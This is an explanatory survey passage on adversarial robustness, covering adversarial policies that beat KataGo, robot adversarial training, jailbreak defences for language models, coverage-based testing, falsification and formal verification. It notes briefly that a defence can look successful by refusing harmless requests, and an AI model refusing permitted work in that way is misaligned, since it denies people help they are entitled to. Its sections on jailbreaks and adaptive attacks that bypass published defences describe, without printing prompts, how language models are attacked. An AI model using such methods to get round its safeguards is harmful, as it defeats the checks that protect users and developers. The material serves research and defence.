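An image classifier gives one answer per picture, but a Go program, robot or chatbot makes a series of decisions, and an opponent or user can respond to each one. Adversarial training of these systems has usually stopped the attacks used in training, but attackers who adapt to the retrained system have kept finding new ones that work. The training has also made robots more prone to ordinary mistakes.

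### How a weak opponent beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of these studies, learned by playing against itself. It chooses each move using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move, and recent versions are superhuman at 64 visits.

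Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. It also had to follow the rules of Go, which took the place of a perturbation limit.

The first version of the opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule, and the opponent lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the corrected KataGo, and the opponent learned to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end home computers, it still won 72% of 50 games.

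Training this opponent took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

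### Three defences for Go

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The opponent won none of 50 games against the newest version as of May 2023, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against that version. The retrained opponent won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

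In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs play far better than people, an attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and playing well does not conflict with resisting attacks. Because they had no perturbation limit with which to define robustness, they looked for a program that makes no losing blunders a person would avoid, takes a lot of computation to train an opponent against, and can overcome its weaknesses with more search.

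Their second defence was nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. KataGo uses a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition. For the third defence, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

| Defence | Opponent | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
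|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wang and colleagues' original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New strategy without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last opponent of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
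| Nine rounds | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

Both kinds of adversarial training worked against the opponents they included. The original opponent never beat a KataGo version trained on ring positions, but further training with 8% of the computation used for the defence raised the opponent's win rate to as much as 92%. In the nine-round contest, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against the opponent it had just trained on. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, then won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, which suggests that the nine rounds gave some protection when KataGo searched more.

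Most of the successful opponents still used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but KataGo's resistance to one kind of ring did not extend to others. Image networks similarly resisted one kind of change and failed under another. At 512 visits, the vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original opponent, which had never trained against it, so the convolutional design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

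These results do not rule out that much more adversarial training would work. Defending against a fixed opponent took little computation, but finding new opponents took 18 times as much as training KataGo against them, so the nine rounds covered few strategies.

### Robots

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested a wheeled robot that follows a person. One of its networks recognizes gestures in camera images that switch the robot on or off. They trained this network against one-step attacks with limits of 0 (ordinary training), 1 and 2 brightness levels out of 255, changes too small for people to see, and ran the robot through seven scenarios. The robot misread two gestures with ordinary training, two at a limit of 1, and 18 at a limit of 2. Accuracy on unaltered validation images fell from 98.4% to 71.9%.

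A second network turned distance measurements from a laser scanner into driving commands. Lechner and colleagues trained it with a stricter relative of adversarial training that also proves that the network never commands forward motion towards a close obstacle. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. Networks trained to prevent this rare but dangerous failure failed more often in ordinary driving, completing five, four and none of the scenarios under three increasingly strict versions of the requirement.

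In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 networks to see whether newer methods changed this conclusion. In a driving simulator, most of the networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter, the seasons they had trained on, without leaving the road. No network adversarially trained at the larger perturbation limits, up to 8/255, drove safely. None of the adversarially trained networks could handle autumn or night.

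Adversarial training worked better for gesture recognition than for driving. The largest vision transformer, trained at 8/255 with adversarial changes to its weights as well as its inputs, scored 88.9% on newly collected images and 89.7% on validation images under attack. The most accurate ordinary network scored 94.1% on the new images and 0.8% under attack. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the added robustness "by an order of magnitude". That fits the driving results, but in the gesture task the robust model was only about five points less accurate on new images and 89 points more accurate under one kind of attack. Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how likely anyone is to attack the robot.

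Newer robot models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, are also vulnerable. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion weights. A ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 lowered its success rate by 20 percentage points on two tasks and 45 on a third. On a fourth task, which the model completed 10% of the time without an attack, the attack raised success by 33 points because it disrupted the model's usual mistake. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports partial gains from robust training of the same model. Success rose from 49.3% to 64.5% under adversarial instructions, and from 11.8% to 24.9% when the testers added a bias to the robot's actions.

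### Training language models on adversarial prompts

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't change it by an arbitrarily small amount. The best-known attacks are jailbreaks, prompts that make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The most direct defence is to find adversarial prompts and train the model on them.

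In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial training mainly on classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, for tasks such as recognising spam. In each round, they altered 200 texts to try to fool the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved, without the loss seen in image classifiers.

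The resistance also held against a stronger version of the same attack. When the testers moved the adversarial text to a nearby part of the prompt, large models kept most of their resistance and small models kept less of it. When they moved the text farther away, no model reliably resisted.

Size alone does not make language models robust. Before adversarial training, the attack on the spam task succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a reward model, which scores other models' answers, and found that the middle one was generally the most robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that larger models take more computation to attack but do not resist jailbreaks correspondingly better.

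Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. Let D be the computation that a developer spends on adversarial training, and A the computation that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On the spam task, their results roughly follow

A = constant × D^s, with s below 1

for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, the developer would have to spend four times as much to make the attacker spend twice as much. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. If that trend continues, attacks on very large models could eventually cost more than the defence, but this is an extrapolation from classifiers.

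### Training on internal activations

Searching for adversarial prompts is slow because a gradient shows how to change numbers, but a prompt consists of words. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, developers can alter these numbers, or the activations in later layers, much as PGD alters pixels. The altered numbers need not match any prompt a user could type.

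Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use such a method. For a prompt x, a harmful answer y and a refusal r, the training program looks for a change δ to the embeddings that raises

log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ),

and then adjusts the weights to lower it. A second term penalises changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, which helps to keep the model useful.

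They put no limit on the size of the perturbation δ and restricted only the number of steps in the search for it. A limit keeps a perturbation from changing a photograph's correct label, but a prompt has no such label, because the model should avoid the harmful answer whatever the prompt.

Models trained on altered embeddings can still fail when someone rewords a request. Hu and colleagues explain that the training covers changes around a fixed set of prompts, but that set covers little of natural language. Image networks have a similar gap between training and test images. To narrow the gap for language models, Hu and colleagues used a second language model to write more varied training prompts. Two models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 14 billion, then resisted attacks considerably better than models trained with earlier methods.

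They also prove that if the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most τ on average, measured as a difference in probability, and the worst-case loss lies between −M and M, then the average loss on generated prompts is within 2Mτ of the average on real ones. With τ = 0.1, the error could be a tenth of the loss's full range. But nobody knows the true distribution of such prompts, so τ is unknown. A bound on the average also doesn't rule out a successful attack, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

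Other researchers have combined or simplified these methods. *MixAT* (2025) found that training on both adversarial prompts and altered embeddings generalises better than training on either alone. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents a method that needs fewer computing resources than retraining all of a model's weights, but it has so far been tested only on classifiers.

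### Attacks without an agreed limit

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier must keep the image close to the original, but harmful instructions from a language model are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so any prompt may count as an attack. Without a stated set of permitted inputs, developers cannot calculate certified accuracy as they can for image classifiers.

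Success is also harder to measure for language models. A program can check whether a classifier gave the wrong label, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers. That model can be wrong or vulnerable to attack itself. A defence can also look successful by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. Companies change their models without notice, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

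Automated attacks on image classifiers find worse cases than people do, but Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that human experts still beat automated methods at attacking language models. A language model may therefore be much less robust than its score on an automated test indicates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences for language models, much as earlier ones had done for images.

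Some researchers think that language models might be easier to secure than image classifiers in one respect, because they only have to avoid certain answers, while a classifier has to label every image correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that the same harmful knowledge can be expressed in many ways, so it is hard to specify what a model must never write. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack in typical cases, but see little improvement in the worst case.

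They recommend that researchers who want to advance the science also study narrower problems with formal definitions, like those used for small changes to images. One option is to limit how much of a sentence an attacker may change. Researchers could then compare defences fairly, but a model that passed such a test would still face users who can type anything.

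## Why did researchers turn to testing and falsification, and what can these show?

Adversarial training can make a network harder to fool, but it does not measure how many harmful inputs remain. Engineers who build aircraft or car brakes test their systems under many conditions and, where they can, prove that the systems meet their requirements. In 2017, two early researchers of adversarial examples called for both testing and proof for neural networks. Proofs took too much computation for large networks, so many groups worked on better tests instead.

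### From attacks to tests and proofs

In a 2017 blog post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot define testing as running a system in several conditions and watching for defects. They define verification as a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave in a very wide range of conditions. Finding n harmful inputs shows that there are at least n, but security requires some confidence that there are at most n. Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that systems should be verified, but that researchers so far knew only how to test them.

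The same post overstates what testing can show. It presents CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, and says that high accuracy against one of them "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". This contradicts the post's own argument, and researchers later broke many defences that had survived standard attacks.

Researchers began proving properties of neural networks before anyone discovered adversarial examples in them. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella built a program that could prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of an input. Their network had six neurons, three of them hidden, according to Kwiatkowska's 2018 conference talk, *Safety verification for deep neural networks*. By 2017 a newer program could handle about 300 neurons, while large image classifiers had millions.

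In her talk, Kwiatkowska distinguishes verification, which rules out adversarial examples, from falsification, which searches for them. She describes falsification in her slides as "good for attacks, no guarantees". In her 2019 paper, she explains that researchers developed tests with high coverage because verifying state-of-the-art networks is so computationally hard. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) likewise describe testing as a way to handle larger networks by giving up proofs. They were thinking of certification, in which a manufacturer has to convince an authority such as the European Aviation Safety Agency that a new aircraft works safely before it goes into service. A large set of well-chosen tests can support that case.

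### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Tests cannot reveal a mistake in a line that never runs. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks, because almost every input runs the same lines of code with different numbers. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input gave 100% code coverage in most of the networks they tested.

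They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one unit of the network, which combines outputs of the previous layer into a single number. For a set of tests T and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons).

The single input that ran all the code gave neuron coverage below 10%. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that tells faces from cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. If the network mislabels people with red noses as cars, ordinary photographs will rarely reveal the error, because few of them activate both neurons. But a tester can also achieve full neuron coverage without a photograph that activates both at once, because a picture of a red car and a picture of an ordinary face together cover the two neurons.

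A tester also has to know when an answer is wrong, and labelling new images by hand is slow. DeepXplore, a program by Pei and colleagues, avoids this by comparing several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an image that they all label alike. It then uses a gradient to change the image so that one network's score for that label falls, the other networks' scores stay high, and the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet rises. The tester can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting. In one case, darkening a road image slightly made a steering network turn right, into a guardrail, instead of left. DeepXplore found thousands of errors across 15 networks, taking less than a second per error on average on a laptop.

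If two networks give different labels to an image, at least one of them is wrong. They may also both be wrong when they agree, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others.

### A stricter criterion from avionics

Huang, the first author of the 2018 survey, objects in the lecture slides *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that 100% neuron coverage is too easy to reach. How easy it is depends on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and measured coverage in eight networks. Average coverage was 85.6% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75, so a coverage figure means little unless the tester also reports the threshold.

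For the most critical aircraft software, official guidance recommends a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Huang's example is the decision

d = (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4.

Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, try every condition both ways. They would still miss a programmer's mistake such as leaving out "b = 0", because d would come out the same in both tests. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

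| a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | true | false |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | false |

Between the top two rows, a > 3 is the only condition that changes, and d changes with it. Other pairs of rows show the same for b = 0 and c ≠ 4. If the programmer had left out "b = 0", the third test would give false instead of true.

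Huang and two co-workers adapted this idea to networks by treating each neuron as a condition for the neurons in the next layer. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if, between one input and the other, the earlier neuron is the only one in its layer to switch between active and inactive, and the later neuron also switches. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each contain a million such pairs. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports MC/DC and five other coverage measures.

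A tester could go further and try every combination of active and inactive neurons in the whole network, but Huang notes that there can be more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Even one test per combination would not be a proof, because inputs that activate the same neurons can still get different scores and therefore different labels.

Random inputs rarely meet such precise requirements. Concolic testing looks for suitable inputs by combining concrete runs of the network with symbolic calculation. To activate a given neuron, the program works as follows:

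1. It runs the existing tests and picks an inactive neuron that came close to being active. A neuron at −1 takes priority over one at −100.
2. It takes the test that came closest and requires every neuron in the earlier layers to stay active or inactive, as it was. Under this restriction, the calculation up to the chosen neuron is linear.
3. It solves for the smallest change to the input that makes the neuron's value positive.
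4. It runs the network on the new input, updates the coverage and checks whether the label has changed.

Suppose the neuron's value is −1, and the slopes of that value with respect to the pixels add up to 50, ignoring their signs. Changing each pixel by just over 0.02 can then raise the value above 0, provided that no earlier neuron switches. In Huang's comparison, this method reached 97.9% neuron coverage on an MNIST network, and DeepXplore reached 80.5% to 82.5%.

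A tester has found an adversarial example when a small change to a correctly labelled image alters the network's answer but not the correct label. If concolic testing reaches full coverage without finding one, this shows only that the tests meet the coverage requirements.

### Transformations that should not change the answer

A tester without labels or a second network can change an input in a way that should not change the answer, then compare the network's answers before and after. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. In her talk, Kwiatkowska suggests using scratches, weather conditions and changes of camera angle. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools of this kind for self-driving cars. DeepTest applies simple geometric transformations to road images, guided by neuron coverage, and checks the steering angle. DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow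 to road photographs, and it exposed new errors even though it does not measure coverage.

The tester has to choose transformations that leave the correct answer unchanged. Adding snow to an image should not alter the direction of the road, but a driver may rightly slow down in snow, so this test would be misleading for a network that controls speed. If the network gives different answers to the original and transformed inputs when the correct answer is the same, at least one of its answers is wrong. Matching answers show that the network is consistent on that pair of inputs, but both may be wrong.

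### Does higher coverage find more defects?

Coverage-guided testing relies on the assumption that tests which activate more neurons find more defects. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined this assumption with 2,095 sets of 100 images each. They altered the images with PGD or another standard attack, modified with an added term that rewards activating more neurons. They varied the weight of this term to get sets with different coverage, then compared each set's coverage with the share of its attacks that succeeded. Eight networks, four thresholds and two attacks gave 64 possible correlations.

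Only two of the 64 were strong and positive, and both came from one small MNIST network. Another 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests. It is weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of existing tests, because the added term competes with the attack. Average attack success fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. The study also counted only successful attacks as defects, not errors on ordinary images. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not claim that neuron coverage is useless, and they note that they measured correlation rather than causation.

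Earlier studies had attributed the many faults they found to high coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the simultaneous search for adversarial examples probably found those faults. DeepXplore fits this explanation because it pushes one network towards a different answer while activating new neurons.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accepted that the existing criteria correlate poorly with the quality of a test set, and proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) as a better measure. NLC measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary and how they vary together.

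*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower NLC. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues ignore any test that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final value is 100 if the tests with outputs of 10 and −10 come first and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest value for one network was 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

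Their broader objection applies to every coverage criterion. A broad set of ordinary inputs may cover much of the network and reveal no faults, even when a set of unusual inputs that covers little of it reveals many. They argue that researchers should judge criteria on many kinds of fault, including mistakes developers make when building a network, and not just on adversarial examples.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that merely contained noise, so most of the extra coverage came from the inputs being new. Coverage tracked variety much better than it tracked errors, rising with the diversity of the test set in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of adversarial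 examples by less than 5%.

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 studies and found no consensus on how to evaluate coverage criteria. Among the studies that generate test inputs, 36 report how many errors they found, but only eight examine what the coverage guidance itself contributed. Testers can reasonably use coverage to notice that a test set lacks variety, but high coverage is not evidence that few defects remain.

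### What a run of passed tests proves

Coverage does not give a failure rate, but random sampling can put a limit on one. Suppose that a network fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use. A tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that the network passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n passes would have had less than a 5% chance. The tester can therefore put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

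After 1,000 passes the limit is 0.3%, and after a million it is three in a million. To show that the failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion passes. One failure among the n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The factor of three matters in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a car that drives a million miles without intervention. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, a million miles without a failure shows only that the rate is below three failures per million miles.

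The limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. The linear classifier described earlier would almost certainly pass a million tests with random changes to the cat image with a score of 0.5. The tester could correctly conclude that such changes fool the classifier less than three times in a million, but an attacker who chooses the direction of each change would still fool it every time.

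The formula also does not apply to tests that someone has selected, such as a set of known attacks. Developers lose the guarantee if they retrain a network until it passes a fixed set of tests, because they have fitted the network to those tests. The tester also has to recognise every failure, which is difficult when the correct answers are unknown.

### Falsifying a whole system

Random tests take a long time to find rare failures, so falsification directs the search towards them. Gradient attacks on image classifiers are the simplest falsifiers. They search for violations of local robustness, which is a property of a single output. A self-driving car usually crashes after a series of decisions, each of which changes what its camera records next, so the specification has to cover the whole drive.

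Engineers can write such specifications in temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The requirement that a car never hits an obstacle becomes

always, from time 0 to time T: dist(t) > 0,

where dist(t) is the distance between them. In signal temporal logic, a version for measurements that change over time, each simulated run also gets a number that shows how nearly it violates the requirement. The literature calls this number "robustness", but "margin" avoids confusion with the robustness of a classifier. The rules for calculating it are short:

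- For a condition such as dist > 5, the margin is the distance minus 5.
- For "always", it is the smallest margin at any time during the run.
- For "eventually", it is the largest.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two margins.
- For "not A", it is the margin of A with the opposite sign.

If the distance to the obstacle falls from 40 metres to 4 and the car stops there, the margin for "always dist > 0" is 4. For the stricter requirement "always dist > 5", it is −1, and the negative sign means the car violated the requirement.

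An optimiser uses the margin much as PGD uses the loss. It simulates a drive, calculates the margin, changes the starting conditions and tries again, until the margin drops below zero or time runs out. In an ordinary test, a car that stops 12 metres short and a car that stops 3 metres short both pass. The second has a smaller margin because it came closer to a crash, so the optimiser can try similar starting conditions to find worse cases. The optimiser needs only the simulation results, so it can test software too complicated for a proof.

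### A braking system with a faulty camera

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, applied this method to a simulated car that brakes automatically for a stationary car ahead. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that range, the system relies on a camera and the neural network AlexNet to detect the other car. The braking car starts up to 60 metres away, at up to 40 miles per hour. Each camera picture has 1,000 × 600 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so there are 256¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, far too many to search directly.

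Dreossi and colleagues first simulated the system without AlexNet, using an imaginary classifier that is always right and then one that is always wrong. For many speeds and distances, the outcome was the same with both, so the camera made no difference. In the remaining combinations, the car stops in time with the perfect classifier but crashes with the always-wrong one. The researchers call these combinations the region of uncertainty.

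They then looked for pictures that AlexNet gets wrong. They generated images of a car on a desert road, varying only the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, and ran AlexNet on 1,000 of them, spread evenly over the possibilities. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane and to miss cars in the middle of the road. Finally, they put misclassified pictures into the full simulation at speeds and distances from the region of uncertainty and calculated the margin for "always dist > 0".

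| Starting speed | Starting distance | Does AlexNet detect the car? | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | No | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | No | −23.86 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Yes (car moved sideways) | 9.09 | Stops in time |
| 31 mph | 56 m | No | −24.38 | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Yes (car moved sideways) | 12.41 | Stops in time |
| 28 mph | 50 m | No | 9.93 | Stops in time |

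Moving the other car sideways, while keeping the speed and distance the same, turned a collision into a safe stop, so the camera's error caused the crash. But at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, AlexNet missed the car and the system still stopped in time. Inception-v3, a newer network, missed a car less than five metres away, but this had no effect because the system does not use the camera at that distance. A tester who looked only at the classifier would have counted all of these errors equally.

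In a second simulation, the network had to recognise cows on the road from camera images. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but most of the images it misclassified during the search led to a collision.

Each collision proves that the simulated system violates its requirement, and anyone can repeat the run to check. It does not prove that a real car would crash, because the simulator may misrepresent the brakes or the pictures and because, as Dreossi and colleagues point out, real self-driving cars combine readings from several sensors. If the search had found no collision, that would not have proved the system safe at the untested speeds and distances or with the untested pictures. For systems as complex as this one, they write, "one cannot expect to prove system correctness."

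### Adaptive stress testing

A falsifier may find a failure that hardly ever happens or that no system could prevent. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Their method looks for the most likely failure instead of the most severe one. It requires a probability model of everything in the surroundings that varies by chance, such as wind, sensor errors and the behaviour of other drivers. If x₁, x₂, …, x_T are these disturbances over the course of a run, the method tries to maximise

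p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T)

among the runs that end in a failure, where each probability may depend on the state of the simulation at that moment.

The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices bring the highest reward. Here the program chooses the disturbances, and the simulator returns how likely they were and whether a failure occurred. The reward at each step is log p(x), because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), a run without a failure also incurs a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed one. This penalty guides the program toward failures before it has found any.

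Suppose the disturbances are gusts of wind whose strengths follow a bell curve, and either one gust of 4 standard deviations or ten gusts of 1 standard deviation can cause a crash. A gust of z standard deviations lowers the total reward by z²/2 compared with calm air, so the single gust lowers it by 8 and the ten gusts lower it by 5 in total. The sequence of ten mild gusts is therefore e³, or about 20, times as likely as the single violent one, and it is the more useful warning for the designers.

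Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They searched for the most likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft and reported them to the developers. They also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and looked for encounters in which only the new system failed. This comparison is useful when a system already has a good safety record, because a replacement can be better on average and still introduce new failures.

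Other researchers have since extended the method. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than the tree search used for aircraft and found failures that were more likely to occur. The 2020 paper on flight management systems tested software that predicts an aircraft's path, using a reward based on both the severity and the likelihood of a failure. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), the search also uses critical states that human experts have identified.

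When adaptive stress testing finds a failure, it shows that a particular series of events defeats the simulated system and how likely that series is under the probability model. The search may still have missed a more likely failure. It also does not give the total risk, because many unlikely failures can add up to a substantial risk. When the search finds no failure, the 3/n limit does not apply, because the program chose the disturbances instead of drawing them at random. To get that limit, a developer has to run the same simulator with random disturbances, and the result depends on how well the probability model matches the real world.

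## How does formal verification prove that no adversarial example exists?

A formal verifier is a program that analyzes all permitted inputs at once instead of running the network on a selection of them. It tries to prove that no permitted input leads to a forbidden output. If the proof fails, some verifiers return an input that leads to one. Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed formula, although a very long one.

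### A set of inputs, a network and a forbidden output

The user gives the verifier a set of inputs, a network, and a description of the outputs that must not occur. For local robustness at a photograph x of a cat, the set contains every image x′ whose pixel values satisfy

xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1,

and an output is forbidden if another label scores at least as high as "cat". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a common format for such questions. Each specification in this format defines a counterexample, and the verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits the definition.

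A very small network is enough to compare the methods. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units, P and Q:

P = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), Q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = P + Q.

Suppose the correct label always scores 2.5. Then no adversarial example exists if the wrong label scores below 2.5 for every permitted input. If the correct label always scores 3.5 instead, the wrong label only has to score below 3.5, which is easier to prove.

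Testing the four corners of the square of permitted inputs does not by itself prove that y stays below 2.5, because the square contains infinitely many other points. The network gives y = 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and y = 0 at the other two corners. Its maximum does lie at a corner, because y is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights and so can only curve upwards. Other networks can have their maximum elsewhere. For example, y = 1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) is 0 at every corner and 1 in the middle.

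### Two cases for every unit

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. As in concolic testing, fixing the state of every unit makes the network linear. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can then find the highest output. The example has four combinations of states:

| P | Q | Formula for y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x₁ | 2 |
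| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

These cases cover the whole square, so y never exceeds 2. But every additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can find one or rule it out in a reasonable time for every network. Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes

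1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 in every other case. The network adds up the values of its n clauses. The sum can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that could always answer quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the proof needs extra units to exclude those values. Katz and colleagues' published condition fails to do this, because an input of 0.5 satisfies it. A small change repairs the proof by requiring that ReLU(0.25 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.75) equal 0.25, which, for x between 0 and 1, is true only if x is exactly 0 or 1.

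NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so a verifier may take impossibly long on a network built from a logic puzzle and still be fast on many networks trained for practical tasks.

### Constraint solving in Reluplex

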